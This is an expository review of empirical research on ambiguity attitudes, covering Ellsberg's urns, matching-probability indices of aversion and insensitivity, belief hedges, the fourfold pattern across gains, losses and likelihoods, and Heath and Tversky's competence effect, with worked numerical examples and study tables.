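# Empirical evidence on ambiguity attitudes among experts, officials and strategic decision makers

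## What is an attitude to ambiguity, and how is it measured?

In decision theory, ambiguity is uncertainty in which a person knows the possible outcomes but not their probabilities. The textbook example is drawing a ball from an urn that holds red and black balls in an undisclosed mix, and an everyday one is whether a share index will rise or fall over the next hundred days. Risk is uncertainty with known probabilities, as at a roulette table. The economist Frank Knight drew a similar distinction in 1921 and argued that entrepreneurs earn their profit by acting where nobody knows the probabilities.

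A person's attitude to ambiguity is how much their willingness to bet changes when the odds are unknown rather than known, if their beliefs about the chances stay the same. Under that condition, someone who prefers known odds is ambiguity averse, someone who prefers unknown odds is ambiguity seeking, and someone who is indifferent is ambiguity neutral.

Much of the evidence on these attitudes comes from students making small bets in laboratories. Insurers, physicians, investors and politicians face unknown odds at work, with far more at stake. So do the heads of AI companies and governments who must choose between racing for a dominant position, with unknown odds of winning it, and settling for an assured share. Whether the student results apply to these people depends a good deal on what the experiments measured.

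*Attitudes Toward Ambiguity Among Self-employed and Incorporated Entrepreneurs* (Åstebro, Fossen and Gutierrez, 2026) distinguishes ambiguity from ignorance, in which a person cannot list what might happen. For example, an urn might hold any number of colours, or something other than balls. All the measures below need an event that someone could bet on, so they cover only ambiguity.

### Ellsberg's two urns

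The standard example comes from Daniel Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), which describes two urns of 100 balls each. The known urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls. The unknown urn also holds only red and black balls, but the player is not told how many of each. The player names a colour, draws one ball and wins $100 if it is that colour.

Asked about the unknown urn alone, people typically do not mind which colour they bet on. Offered a choice of urn, most take the known one, and they do so for black and for red alike. No single probability fits that pair of choices:

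- Preferring the known urn for black implies that black has a chance below 1/2 in the unknown urn.
- Preferring the known urn for red implies that red has a chance below 1/2 there too, yet the two chances must add up to 1.

Ellsberg was challenging the leading theory of the time, by the statistician Leonard Savage, in which a rational person acts as if every event had a probability and then maximises expected utility. Ellsberg did not think the urn choices were a slip, because many reasonable people, including Savage, kept to their choices after thinking the matter through. A minority preferred the unknown urn for both colours, which violates the theory just as much.

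In the same year, the decision theorist Howard Raiffa replied that a person could toss a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on. If the share of red balls in the unknown urn is r, the chance of winning is then ½·r + ½·(1 − r), which is ½ whatever the value of r. Anyone with a coin can therefore turn the unknown urn into a known one, and should pay nothing to avoid it. This argument has some force as advice, but most people still want the known urn. The coin toss also causes problems for measurement, as discussed below.

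### Beliefs, risk and ambiguity

Aversion to not knowing the odds is an attitude to ambiguity. Pessimism about the odds and aversion to gambling even at known odds are not, although a person with any of the three may be called "cautious".

Åstebro and colleagues separate beliefs, attitudes to risk and attitudes to ambiguity with an example of two investors considering a project that returns $1 million if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. Both investors put the chance of success at 40%. If that 40% were a known probability, both would invest up to $400,000, so they share the same attitude to risk. But because the 40% is only their own estimate, investor A will invest at most $300,000 and investor B at most $200,000. Since their beliefs and risk attitudes are the same, the difference must come from their attitudes to ambiguity, and B is more averse to it.

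Risk aversion is different from ambiguity aversion. A risk-averse person prefers $50 for sure to an even chance of $100. Such a person may still be ambiguity neutral, which means being indifferent between betting on either of Ellsberg's urns.

Outside the laboratory, nobody holds the other two things fixed, so a decision alone, even a famous one, does not reveal an ambiguity attitude. A founder who turns down a buyout may be unusually optimistic about the firm, or may have an ordinary opinion of it but an unusual tolerance for unknown odds. Similarly, Li, Turmunkh and Wakker (2018) argue in *Trust as a decision under ambiguity* that a person who refuses to rely on a stranger may think no worse of strangers than other people do, but dislike unknown odds.

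### From a choice to a number

The oldest measure is direct choice, in which experimenters offer both urns and count how many subjects choose each. Experimenters should let subjects pick the colour, because otherwise those who suspect that the ambiguous urn is stacked have a good reason to avoid it. A single choice shows the direction of the attitude but not its strength. It also misclassifies people who are indifferent but have to choose.

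The ambiguity premium measures the strength of a person's attitude to ambiguity. It is the share of a bet's value that a person gives up to have known odds instead of unknown ones. Investor A values the project at $300,000, but it would be worth $400,000 with known odds, so the premium is 25%. Investor B's premium is 50%.

A premium measured at only one level of likelihood does not separate aversion to ambiguity from responsiveness to news. Suppose that, in the same example, a prototype works and both investors now put the chance of success at 60%. At known odds, each would invest $600,000. A now invests $400,000 and B invests $350,000, so A's premium has risen to 33% and B's has fallen to 42%, although neither investor's attitude has changed. B is still more averse than A but responds more to the news, adding $150,000 while A adds $100,000. An ambiguity-neutral investor would add $200,000.

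Recent work mostly relies on the matching probability, which is the known probability at which a person is indifferent between a bet with known odds and an ambiguous bet for the same prize. To find it, Li and colleagues first had the subject choose between €15 if a specified event happened and a known 50% chance of €15. If the subject chose the bet on the event, the known chance went up in the next question; otherwise, it went down. Four such choices gave a close enough estimate of the matching probability.

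Matching probabilities are very convenient because risk attitude drops out. Both bets pay the same prize, so how much the person values the money doesn't matter. Nor does it matter if the person treats known probabilities oddly. Suppose W(E) is the weight a person gives an event E when deciding, and w(p) is the weight given to a known probability p. Indifference means W(E) = w(m), where m is the matching probability. Baillon, Cabantous and Wakker (2012), in *Aggregating Imprecise or Conflicting Beliefs*, accordingly treat the attitude to uncertainty as a risk attitude plus an ambiguity attitude, and m isolates the ambiguity attitude.

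Suppose now that a person believes an event has probability p, and that we have the matching probability m(p) for many values of p. A straight line usually describes the answers well enough:

m(p) = c + s·p, for 0 < p < 1

For an ambiguity-neutral person c is 0 and s is 1, so that m(p) = p. Two indices describe departures from that:

- Insensitivity: a = 1 − s
- Ambiguity aversion: b = 1 − s − 2c

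The index a measures how flat the line is. At a = 0, matching probabilities move one for one with beliefs. At a = 1, they do not move at all, so the person values bets on likely and unlikely events equally. The index b measures how low the line lies overall. It equals twice the gap between p and m(p) at p = ½, so it is positive for people who are ambiguity averse overall and negative for those who are ambiguity seeking. For losses the signs are reversed, because a high matching probability then means that the person treats the bet as equivalent to a high known chance of losing.

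If m(p) = 0.15 + 0.6p, for example, then a = 0.4 and b = 0.1, which describes a person who is fairly insensitive and mildly averse. This person treats a believed chance of 90% like a known chance of 69%, and a believed chance of 50% like a known 45%. But they treat a believed chance of 10% like a known 21%, so they prefer unknown odds when a gain is unlikely, which a single-number measure would not show.

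All this assumes that the researcher knows p. With an urn, the researcher can infer it from the symmetry between the colours. With experts, researchers have often used the midpoint of the experts' estimates, but experiments by Baillon and colleagues show that this can mislead. Their subjects faced possible losses and heard from two advisers. In one condition, both advisers gave the same range, 20 percentage points wide. In the other, one adviser gave the bottom of that range and the other the top, each as a precise figure. The midpoint was the same in both conditions. Judged against it, subjects were more insensitive with ranges than with known odds, and less insensitive with conflicting figures than with known odds. The researchers' explanation is that subjects gave extra credence to advisers who expressed certainty, so the midpoint did not match what subjects believed. If a researcher uses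 the wrong p, the index will count part of a subject's belief as an attitude to ambiguity.

### Measuring attitudes to real events

Real events, such as a market crash or a rival's next move, have no symmetry from which to infer people's beliefs, and those beliefs differ from person to person. In 2018, Aurélien Baillon and co-authors found a way to measure ambiguity attitudes without knowing these beliefs, and *Belief hedges* (Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues, 2021) generalised it. A belief hedge is a set of events chosen so that the unknown beliefs cancel out.

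Nobody knows how likely a given investor thinks the market is to rise, but the investor's probabilities for "it rises" and "it does not rise" must add up to 100%. If the matching probabilities for the two bets add up to only 90%, pessimism cannot explain the missing ten points, because pessimism about one bet implies optimism about the other.

To get both indices one needs three events that exclude each other and cover everything. Åstebro and colleagues use a Dutch survey that asked about €1,000 invested in the Amsterdam share index. After six months the investment may be worth less than €950, between €950 and €1,100, or more than €1,100. Respondents bet on each of these three single events and on the complement of each, with a prize of €20. Let m₁ be the average matching probability of the three single events and m₂ the average for the three complements. Then:

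- b = 1 − m₁ − m₂
- a = 1 − 3·(m₂ − m₁)

Beliefs do not affect the indices because the probabilities of three mutually exclusive, exhaustive events always average 1/3, and those of their complements always average 2/3. Substituting these averages into the straight line gives m₁ = c + s/3 and m₂ = c + 2s/3. The two formulas then give 1 − s − 2c and 1 − s, the same indices as before. The table shows this with invented numbers for two investors who disagree about the market but share the attitude m(p) = 0.15 + 0.6p.

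| Value of €1,000 after six months | Gloomy investor: belief | Gloomy investor: matching probability | Hopeful investor: belief | Hopeful investor: matching probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below €950 | 20% | 27% | 5% | 18% |
| €950 to €1,100 | 50% | 45% | 35% | 36% |
| Above €1,100 | 30% | 33% | 60% | 51% |
| Average of single events (m₁) | 33.3% | 35% | 33.3% | 35% |
| Not below €950 | 80% | 63% | 95% | 72% |
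| Not €950 to €1,100 | 50% | 45% | 65% | 54% |
| Not above €1,100 | 70% | 57% | 40% | 39% |
| Average of complements (m₂) | 66.7% | 55% | 66.7% | 55% |

Both investors have b = 0.1 and a = 0.4. A researcher who saw only the bets on "above €1,100" would have wrongly concluded that the gloomy investor was more averse to ambiguity.

With this method, the ambiguous event can be another person's choice. Li and colleagues had 182 participants from a university laboratory's subject pool bet on how a partner would act in a trust game. The median participant was ambiguity neutral (b = 0), which the researchers had not predicted, but individuals ranged from strongly ambiguity seeking (b = −0.78) to strongly averse (b = 0.58). The median of a was 0.16, which indicates insensitivity. This suggests that students who avoid ambiguity in urn bets do not necessarily avoid it elsewhere.

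Some people answer inconsistently under this method, for instance by valuing a bet on "above €1,100" more highly than one on "above €950". Li and colleagues dropped 20 of their 182 participants for repeated errors of this sort. Payment creates a subtler problem. Experimenters usually pay out on one answer drawn at random, and a random draw between a bet on an event and a bet on its complement gives a known even chance of winning, as Raiffa's coin does. An ambiguity-averse subject who notices this can accept both bets and look neutral. Baillon, Halevy and Li, in *Randomize at your own Risk*, point out that experimenters cannot assume how people treat such a pair, since some may combine the bets and others may consider each question in isolation. Both the Dutch survey and the trust experiment selected the question that would count before subjects answered, which should make combining less natural.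 Any remaining hedging pulls the results towards neutrality, so measured aversion is more likely too small than too large.

### The worst case and the best case

The indices describe behaviour, and theorists have proposed rules that could produce it. In one common rule, maxmin, a person judges each option by its expected value under the worst probability they consider possible. A weighted version, also common, averages the expected values under the worst and best probabilities, with a weight that represents the person's pessimism or optimism.

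Suppose a player thinks the unknown urn holds between 30 and 70 black balls. Under maxmin, a bet that pays $100 is worth $30 on either color from the unknown urn and $50 on either color from the known urn, so the player makes the common choice of the known urn. Under the weighted rule, the bet on the unknown urn is worth $30 plus $40 times the weight on the best case, so a player who weights the best and worst cases equally is indifferent between the urns.

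The weighted rule also gives the indices a second interpretation. Suppose a person gives weight 1 − a to the estimate p and, for the rest, regards any probability as possible. The worst probability is then (1 − a)·p and the best is (1 − a)·p + a. If the person puts weight α on the best case and 1 − α on the worst, then m(p) = (1 − a)·p + α·a, which is the same straight line as before, and b equals a·(1 − 2α). Under this interpretation, a is the amount of ambiguity the person perceives, and α is how optimistic the person is about it. Pure maxmin sets α to 0, which puts the matching probability below p at every likelihood. So a person who will pay more for a long shot when its odds are unknown is not following maxmin.

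### From students to professionals

There is reason to doubt that indices measured in students carry over to underwriters or ministers. In *Ambiguity attitudes*, Trautmann and van de Kuilen (2015) reviewed the experiments and found mixed results on both what strengthens or weakens the attitude and how it relates to behaviour outside the laboratory.

People who cannot stand unknown odds can avoid occupations full of them, or leave early, so those who remain are a selected group. Experience may also matter, because professionals get feedback, learn rules of thumb and know their field, and people are often more willing to bet on what they know. The effects of selection and experience are hard to separate. Åstebro and colleagues found practically no correlation between ambiguity aversion and the years people had spent in their current self-employment, which would fit selection better than learning.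 But they had only 70 self-employed people and 11 owners of incorporated firms, and samples that small would reveal only a strong relation.

In their survey, ambiguity aversion helped to predict who ran an incorporated firm when it was measured with bets on the share index, but not when it was measured with Ellsberg's urns. This is some reason to prefer bets on real events, but it does not show that urns are useless for studying professionals. The urn sample contained only about seven owners of incorporated firms, and the urn questions date from 2010, while the share-index questions date from 2018 to 2021.

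The stakes were also small. Respondents to the Dutch survey could expect about €13.50, participants in the trust experiment received €14.87 on average, and nobody could lose anything. A professional who makes a bad bet can lose a job, a company or a patient, and we can learn little from a €20 bet about how attitudes change when the stakes are that high.

Accountability is the hardest difference between experimental and professional decisions to reproduce in the laboratory. Student subjects don't have to justify their choices to anyone. An underwriter who loses money on a policy can defend the decision to the board more easily after following the mortality table than after acting on a hunch. That should push professionals towards known odds. But officials can also be blamed for holding back when a gamble would have paid off, so accountability may not always encourage caution.

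## When do people prefer unknown odds to known ones?

Ellsberg's urns offer an even chance of winning money, and most later experiments kept to that case. Ellsberg suspected that it was a special one. In his thesis, as Baillon and Emirmahmutoglu (2018), in *Zooming In on Ambiguity Attitudes*, point out, he wrote that the results might reverse for unlikely events. Later experiments have largely supported him, and have found that attitudes also change when people stand to lose:

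| | Gains | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| Even or high likelihood | Aversion | Seeking |
| Low likelihood | Seeking | Aversion |

People tend to prefer unknown odds for unlikely gains and likely losses, and known odds for likely gains and unlikely losses. Researchers call this the fourfold pattern. *Testing Ambiguity Models through the Measurement of Probabilities for Gains and Losses* (Baillon and Bleichrodt, 2015) reports it in two experiments with bets on stock indices. Business owners showed the same pattern for losses when they considered storm damage.

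Insensitivity explains much of the pattern. The person whose matching probabilities follow m(p) = 0.15 + 0.6p treats a believed chance of 10% like a known 21%. This person therefore prefers the unknown odds to a known 10% if the event wins €20, but prefers the known 10% if the event costs €20. The person treats a believed 90% like a known 69%, so when the alternative is a known 90%, both preferences reverse. The same weak response to likelihood produces all four cells, without separate attitudes to gains and losses.

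Economists have used ambiguity aversion to explain why many households own no shares and why people turn down free genetic tests. Many of these cases involve losses or unlikely events, where people may not be averse to ambiguity.

### Gains, losses and mixed bets in one experiment

Earlier experiments that varied the likelihood of an outcome, or whether it was a gain or a loss, had often changed other things too, such as whether the money was real. Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann (2015), in *Ambiguity Aversion is the Exception*, used the same procedure for all seven of their bets and gave each of their 501 participants only one.

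The ambiguous bet was on the colour of a chip drawn from a bag of 100. The bag held at most two colours when the chance was meant to seem like 50%, and at most ten when it was meant to seem like 10%. Participants picked their own colour before they knew anything about the bets. They first chose between the ambiguous bag and one with known odds of 50% or 10%. They then worked through a list of nine such choices with different known odds, which gave their matching probability. Everyone started with €20, and any losses came out of that.

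| Bet | Chose unknown odds | Median matching probability | Close to neutral | Chose unknown odds, others only | Median matching probability, others only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of winning €20 | 39% | 48% | 63% | 15% | 43% |
| 50% chance of losing €20 | 48% | 53% | 78% | 65% | 43% |
| 10% chance of winning €20 | 58% | 12% | 70% | 71% | 15% |
| 10% chance of losing €20 | 63% | 9% | 67% | 28% | 15% |
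| 50% chance of losing €10, otherwise win €10 | 34% | 53% | 82% | 38% | 43% |
| 10% chance of losing €10, otherwise win €10 | 58% | 12% | 67% | 57% | 15% |
| 10% chance of winning €10, otherwise lose €10 | 67% | 12% | 81% | 85% | 15% |

"Others only" leaves out the people close to neutral. In the mixed bets, the matching probability is for the outcome listed first in the row.

In the full sample, participants showed the familiar aversion to unknown odds for an even chance of a gain, but it was modest. Matching probabilities were only slightly below 50%, a difference significant at the 1% level, while the aversion in direct choices was significant only at the 10% level. For an even chance of a loss, participants did not differ significantly from neutral. For an unlikely gain, matching probabilities were significantly above 10%, which indicates a preference for unknown odds, but the 58% who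 chose the unknown odds directly were not a statistically significant majority. For an unlikely loss, 63% chose the unknown odds, although the fourfold pattern implies that most people should avoid them.

But most participants were close to neutral, and their forced choices added noise to the percentages. When Kocher and colleagues excluded them, the fourfold pattern appeared in all four pure bets, in both the direct choices and the matching probabilities.

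This result calls for caution because the exclusion left only 17 to 26 people per bet and the list of nine choices was lopsided. At 10% the list had more room for answers above neutrality than below, and at 50% it had more room below than above. People who answered at random would therefore have tended to produce the fourfold pattern in their matching probabilities. But the direct choices, which didn't use a list, show the same pattern, so the list's design is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

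The study's 2018 published version has a milder title, *Ambiguity aversion is not universal*, which fits the results better. The experiment mostly found neutrality toward ambiguity, with clear attitudes in a minority.

The mixed bets are closer to most business decisions, in which people can both win and lose. For two of the three, direct choices and matching probabilities gave conflicting results. With an even chance of winning or losing €10, two thirds chose the known odds, but their matching probabilities did not differ significantly from neutrality. With a small chance of losing and a large chance of winning, matching probabilities showed ambiguity aversion, while direct choices, if anything, favored the unknown odds.

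The two measures gave the same result only for the bet with a small chance to win and a large chance to lose. Participants preferred the unknown odds on both, with 67% choosing them directly and 11 of the 13 who were not close to neutral favoring them on the other measure. This fits the fourfold pattern, in which people tend to seek ambiguity for both unlikely gains and likely losses. But participants had to take one of two bad bets, with an expected loss of €8 at known odds, so their choices don't show whether they would have taken either one over a sure amount.

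Kocher and colleagues also measured attitudes to known risks and found no significant correlation with attitudes to ambiguity.

### The likelihood at which aversion becomes seeking

For someone whose matching probabilities lie on a straight line, it is easy to find the likelihood at which the attitude to a gain changes. It is the point p* at which the matching probability equals the belief:

c + s·p* = p*, so p* = c / (1 − s)

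In terms of the insensitivity index a and the aversion index b, 1 − s is a and c is (a − b)/2, so

p* = 1/2 − b/(2a)

If a is positive, the person prefers unknown odds for gains below p* and known odds above it. With a = 0.4 and b = 0.1, p* is 0.5 − 0.1/0.8 = 0.375:

| Believed chance of a gain | Matching probability | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18% | Unknown odds |
| 37.5% | 37.5% | Indifferent |
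| 50% | 45% | Known odds |
| 90% | 69% | Known odds |

This person is ambiguity averse overall, yet prefers unknown odds when the believed chance of winning is below 37.5%. This threshold depends on the ratio of b to a. It is 50% when b is zero and 12.5% when b rises to 0.3 and a stays at 0.4. If b is as large as a, the person never prefers unknown odds, however unlikely the gain.

Among Kocher and colleagues' participants who were not close to neutral, the medians for gains were 15% at a believed 10% and 43% at a believed 50%. A line through these points has a = 0.3 and b = 0.14, with a crossover at about 27%. The medians for losses were the same, as expected if insensitivity explains the fourfold pattern. Including everyone lowers a for gains to 0.1, because most people were near neutral, but moves the crossover only slightly, to 30%. These figures are rough, since a line always fits two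 points and different people faced the two bets.

### Thirty countries and a national sample

The broadest test of the pattern gave a less clear-cut result. In *Off the Charts*, l'Haridon, Vieider and colleagues (2018) ran the same experiment with 2,939 students in 30 countries. The students bet on numbered balls from two urns of eight balls each. The transparent urn held one ball of each number from 1 to 8, while in the opaque urn some numbers could be missing and others repeated. The chances ranged from 1/8 to 7/8, and the prize or loss was worth about €20 at local purchasing power.

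For each bet, the researchers found the sure amount that a student considered as good as the bet, once with the transparent urn and once with the opaque one. They then divided the difference between the two amounts by the prize. A result of 0.1 means roughly that the student gave up ten percentage points of the chance of winning to avoid ambiguity.

Students in every country showed insensitivity, but only Nigerian students sought ambiguity on average, and only for losses. For gains, students were on average ambiguity averse in every country, by 8 percentage points overall. For losses, they were still averse in most countries, by about 3 points overall, and the averages in Peru, Tunisia and the UK were compatible with neutrality.

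A straight line fitted to the data shows how insensitivity and near-universal aversion can go together. For gains, aversion grows from about 2 points at a chance of 1/8 to about 15 points at 7/8. For losses, it shrinks from about 7 points at 1/8 to zero at 7/8. Treating these figures as gaps between beliefs and matching probabilities, which is only approximately right, gives values of about 0.17 for both a and b for gains. The crossover, the chance at which aversion is zero, is therefore at zero for gains, and it is at about 85% for losses.

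The students thus responded to likelihood as the fourfold pattern requires, but they were so averse to ambiguity to begin with that they hardly ever preferred it. The studies therefore conflict less than they appear to. Across them, people become relatively more willing to accept ambiguity as a gain becomes less likely or a loss more likely. The findings differ on the point, if any, at which people start to prefer ambiguity to known odds.

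Ambiguity seeking is not confined to students in laboratories. Stephen Dimmock, Roy Kouwenberg and Peter Wakker measured matching probabilities in a representative sample of the Dutch population and found ambiguity seeking for unlikely gains, as l'Haridon and colleagues acknowledge. The respondents' characteristics explained at most about 5% of the variation in their ambiguity indices, so it would have been hard to predict from a person's background whether they were ambiguity averse.

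L'Haridon and colleagues suggest that the global study found so little ambiguity seeking because their students valued the known and unknown bets in separate parts of the session. Attitudes to ambiguity are usually strongest when people compare the two side by side, as they do when researchers measure matching probabilities. This may well explain why the study did not find a preference for unknown odds when a gain was unlikely. It fits the results for an even chance of a gain less well. Side-by-side comparison should have made Kocher and colleagues' participants more averse than the students, but the participants' median matching probability was only 2 points below neutrality, against an average of 8 points in the global study. A median and an average are not strictly comparable, especially when most people are near neutral, but the difference is in the opposite direction from the one this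 explanation predicts.

They also suggest that the stakes were too small to produce ambiguity seeking. The next experiments suggest that larger stakes do encourage it, but Kocher and colleagues offered €20 as well.

Suspicion of the experimenters would fit the direction of the difference better. They chose the winning numbers in the global study, and a student who feared a rigged urn would have valued the unknown bet less for both gains and losses. But when subjects chose the number themselves in a pilot, the researchers found no sign that it mattered. The way the urn is filled is not a promising explanation either, since an experiment comparing four common methods detected no significant differences between them.

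Some of the disagreement may simply be noise. The features of a bet, such as its likelihood, explained about 73% of the variation within students' valuations of gains at known odds, but only 19% of the variation in their aversion to ambiguity. Each measure of aversion was a difference between two valuations, so it carried the errors of both. Even so, ambiguity attitudes are not all noise. Researchers who measured them six times in a general-population sample found that they were stable over time, and sorted people into four groups, each with 20% to 30% of the sample:

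- people who came close to maximising expected utility
- people who were very insensitive and ambiguity averse
- people who were very insensitive and ambiguity seeking
- people who made large errors

A national or global average mixes all of these people together. It can show mild aversion even though a sizeable minority prefers unknown odds.

The pattern for money may not hold for other outcomes. In an experiment on health, ambiguity did not affect choices over gains but made subjects more pessimistic about losses.

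### Very unlikely events

The straight line works reasonably well for chances between about 10% and 90%, but it cannot hold all the way to zero. Under the formula for p*, with a = 0.4 and b = 0.1, the matching probability approaches 15% as the believed chance approaches zero. This person would therefore rather bet on a one-in-a-million event than take a known 14% chance of the same prize, which hardly anyone would do. Matching probabilities must drop towards zero somewhere below the likelihoods that most experiments cover, and the formula does not describe how.

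Baillon and Emirmahmutoglu studied small chances by having 99 students bet on tickets drawn from a bag. Each ticket had a number from 1 to 200, but the students did not know how many tickets the bag held or which numbers were on them. They chose up to six numbers to bet on, which gave them a 0.5% to 3% chance if every number was equally likely. The researchers set the stakes at €300 to make such small chances worth thinking about. One group could win €300, and the other could lose €300 that they had received at the start.

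The researchers did not assume that the students thought all numbers equally likely. They checked instead whether matching probabilities added up. Let E and F be two rare events that cannot both happen, such as two different numbers on the ticket. For an ambiguity-neutral person,

m(E) + m(F) − m(E or F) = 0

The result is positive if the person gives rare events more weight separately than together, and negative if the person neglects them until they form part of something larger. The average result was positive, and more so for losses. About a third of the students were close to neutral. The others all overweighted rare events, some mildly and some extremely.

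This is what one would expect from people who like unknown odds for an unlikely gain and dislike them for an unlikely loss. It is not proof, because one cannot tell whether a matching probability of 2% is higher than the chance a student had in mind without knowing that student's beliefs. It also doesn't show how large the effect is at even smaller odds, and Baillon and Emirmahmutoglu warn against extrapolating from moderate likelihoods to rare events.

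Overweighting unlikely events can make people pay more for insurance. Suppose someone treats two separate disasters, each with a 1% chance, as if each had a known 3% chance, but treats the chance of either happening as a known 4%. An insurer can charge them as if the chance were 4% for one policy covering both disasters, or as if it were 6% for two policies that together give the same protection.

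Experience may work in the opposite direction. In most experiments, people read a description of the bet, but Baillon and Emirmahmutoglu mention work by Ert and Trautmann in which people who had experienced draws from an ambiguous source found its unlikely events less attractive. An investor who has watched dozens of long shots fail might therefore give the next one too little weight, whereas a newcomer would give it too much.

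### How much ambiguity, and how much money

Ellsberg's unknown urn is an extreme case because the player knows nothing about the mix, while most decisions come with some evidence. Researchers at a European business school varied the amount of evidence by giving 98 students eleven covered urns, each with 100 red and black balls. The students saw between one and twelve draws from each of ten urns, and none from the eleventh. They bet on both colours in each urn for a prize of €20, so their beliefs cancelled out, as in a belief hedge.

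The measure of ambiguity was the variance of the probability of red, given only the sample. With no sample, every mix is equally likely and the variance is about 0.083. A sample of two red and six black balls reduces it to 0.019.

On average, students were more averse to urns with more ambiguity, and 73 of the 98 followed this pattern individually. Forty students liked a little ambiguity but disliked a lot. Among students who switched, the average switching point was a variance of 0.018, roughly what remains after eight or nine draws. So the same person may turn down a bet when nothing is known about the odds, yet prefer a bet with a little evidence about the odds to one with fully known odds.

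The researchers estimated each student's switching point by fitting a line through ten urns, and some of these points lie beyond what a sample of twelve balls could have produced. The evidence that students like small amounts of ambiguity is therefore partly extrapolated, and it is weaker than the evidence that aversion increases with ambiguity.

People who avoid unknown odds may also be partly avoiding complexity. In *More Ambiguous or More Complex?*, Aydogan, Berger and Théroude (2023) combined existing data with new experiments and found that preferences can depend on a situation's complexity as well as its ambiguity. If so, someone might accept a simple bet with unknown odds but turn down a complicated one with a similar spread of possible probabilities.

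In an experiment at Addis Ababa University, researchers assigned each student to a prize of either 120 birr (20% to 25% of the typical participant's monthly spending) or 240 birr. Doubling the stakes left average ambiguity aversion unchanged but made attitudes more extreme in both directions. Students with more at stake were more averse to ambiguity for likely gains and unlikely losses, and more ambiguity-seeking for likely losses. They were also more ambiguity-seeking for unlikely gains, though the evidence for this was weaker (p = 0.083).

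Index a rose and index b stayed about the same. If a rose from 0.4 to 0.5 with b at 0.1, the crossover for gains would move from 37.5% to 40%, so higher stakes would make averse people slightly more willing to take a long shot at unknown odds. But the analysis covered only 113 students, after the researchers removed those whose answers ran the wrong way, and the larger prize was still worth only about €40. The €300 bets of Baillon and Emirmahmutoglu suggest that people still overweight rare events at higher stakes. The stakes in both experiments were far smaller than the sums a company or a government can lose.

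### Which decision rules fit the evidence

Under maxmin, people judge each option by its worst case, so known odds never look worse to them than unknown ones, as long as their best estimate lies within the range they consider possible. Maxmin therefore implies ambiguity aversion or neutrality in all four cells of the fourfold pattern.

Suppose someone thinks the chance of winning €20 is between 0% and 20%, with 10% as the best estimate. Under maxmin, this bet is worth nothing, while a bet with a known 10% chance is worth €2. In the study by Kocher and colleagues, the median matching probability for such a bet was 12%, but under maxmin it could be at most 10%. Maxmin therefore fails to describe how people bet on long shots, though one may still recommend it to a regulator who wants to guard against the worst.

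Maxmin fits other evidence better. The students in the global study were averse to ambiguity for almost all gains and most losses, as maxmin predicts. In an experiment with a bingo blower, which tumbles coloured balls too fast to count, simple rules based on the worst case, the best case or a mixture of the two performed better overall than more elaborate theories.

The mixture is the weighted rule, under which m(p) = (1 − a)·p + α·a for gains. This equals p at p* = α, so the crossover is the weight on the best case. With a = 0.4 and α = 0.375, a person who believes that a gain has a 10% chance regards anything from 6% to 46% as possible. Most of that range is above 10%, so m(p) is 21% even though the person is fairly pessimistic. If the same person believes the chance is 90%, the range is 54% to 94%. Most of it is below 90%, and m(p) is 69%.

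Losses are harder to fit. The best case is now the lowest probability of losing. If the person again gives it a weight of 0.375, the matching probability for a believed 50% chance of loss is 30% + 0.625 × 40%, or 55%. The person is therefore averse to ambiguity, whereas people in the fourfold pattern seek it here. To seek ambiguity, the person must give the best case more weight for losses than for gains.

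In prospect theory, a descriptive theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and may weight uncertain events differently in each case. Baillon and Bleichrodt found that it fitted their stock-index data best, ahead of the weighted rule and Choquet expected utility, in which the weights a person gives to events need not add up to one. Models in which a person has the same attitude to ambiguity throughout were inconsistent with most of the data.

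Even the global data are hard to reconcile with a single weight for gains and losses. A single weight implies that people are equally averse to ambiguity at even odds whether they stand to win or lose, but the students were more than twice as averse for gains as for losses.

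## Are people readier to bet on what they know?

The students who produced the fourfold pattern were mostly betting on urns and stock indices, about which they had no special knowledge, whereas professionals mostly bet on things they know well. In *Preference and Belief*, the psychologists Heath and Tversky (1991) proposed the competence hypothesis, that when two events seem equally likely, people prefer to bet on the one in an area where they feel knowledgeable. Researchers now call this preference the competence effect. How knowledgeable people feel depends on what they know relative to what anyone could know, so a well-informed person can still feel ignorant.

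In an earlier experiment, from 1971, players had to hit a target with a dart and also land a roulette wheel on a marked section. A player who hit the target 75% of the time and had a 40% chance on the wheel would win 30% of the time, and the experimenter varied the two parts without changing that overall chance. The players knew the wheel's odds but not their own odds of hitting the target, so ambiguity-averse players should have preferred a hard wheel and an easy target. Instead, 87% of choices favoured skill over chance.

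### Betting on one's own judgement

In the first of Heath and Tversky's five experiments, 55 students answered 30 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as history, geography and sport. They rated their confidence in each answer, from 25% for a pure guess among four options to 100% for certainty. They then chose between betting on their answer and betting on a lottery whose chance of winning matched their stated confidence. A student who was 75% confident, for example, could bet on being right or on drawing one of 75 winning chips from a bag of 100. Twenty-six of the students earned $1.50 for each bet they won on ten randomly selected questions. The others received only course credit.

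| Stated confidence | Bet on own answer, paid students | Bet on own answer, unpaid students |
|---|---|---|
| 25% to 50% | 29% | 22% |
| Between 50% and 75% | 42% | 43% |
| 75% or more | 55% | 69% |

Insensitivity would produce the reverse pattern. When highly confident, the students also tended to choose their own answers at the expense of expected winnings. In a repeat of the experiment, 70% of high-confidence responses favoured the student's own answer even when the lottery offered a 6% higher chance of winning.

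But people are most confident about the quiz questions they know most about, so confidence alone might explain the effect. Heath and Tversky therefore asked people to rate their knowledge separately. Twenty students predicted football games over five weeks, and 100 volunteers at the 1988 Republican convention estimated George Bush's chances of carrying 13 states. At any given probability above 50%, both groups were more willing to bet on their own prediction if they rated their knowledge highly. Asked about their home state, 70% of the volunteers preferred their own judgement to the lottery.

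The next experiment used open-ended questions, such as which film would win the Oscar for best picture, so that even a knowledgeable person's best guess could be a long shot. When the 108 students gave their guess less than a 50% chance, they preferred betting on it to the matched lottery 61% of the time if they felt knowledgeable, but 36% of the time if they did not. These students mostly avoided long shots with unknown odds in areas they felt they knew little about, although the fourfold pattern might suggest that people like all such bets.

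From 110 psychology students, Heath and Tversky then recruited 12 who knew politics but not football and 11 who knew football but not politics. Each student made predictions in both areas and then ranked sets of three bets with the same stated chance of winning. Bets in the student's strong area had the best average rank (1.64), followed by lotteries (2.12) and bets in the weak area (2.23).

This preference reduced the students' chances of winning. The lotteries would have won 69% of the time, bets in the weak area 64% and bets in the strong area 60%. Students were overconfident in both areas, but more so in the strong one, where they were also most eager to bet.

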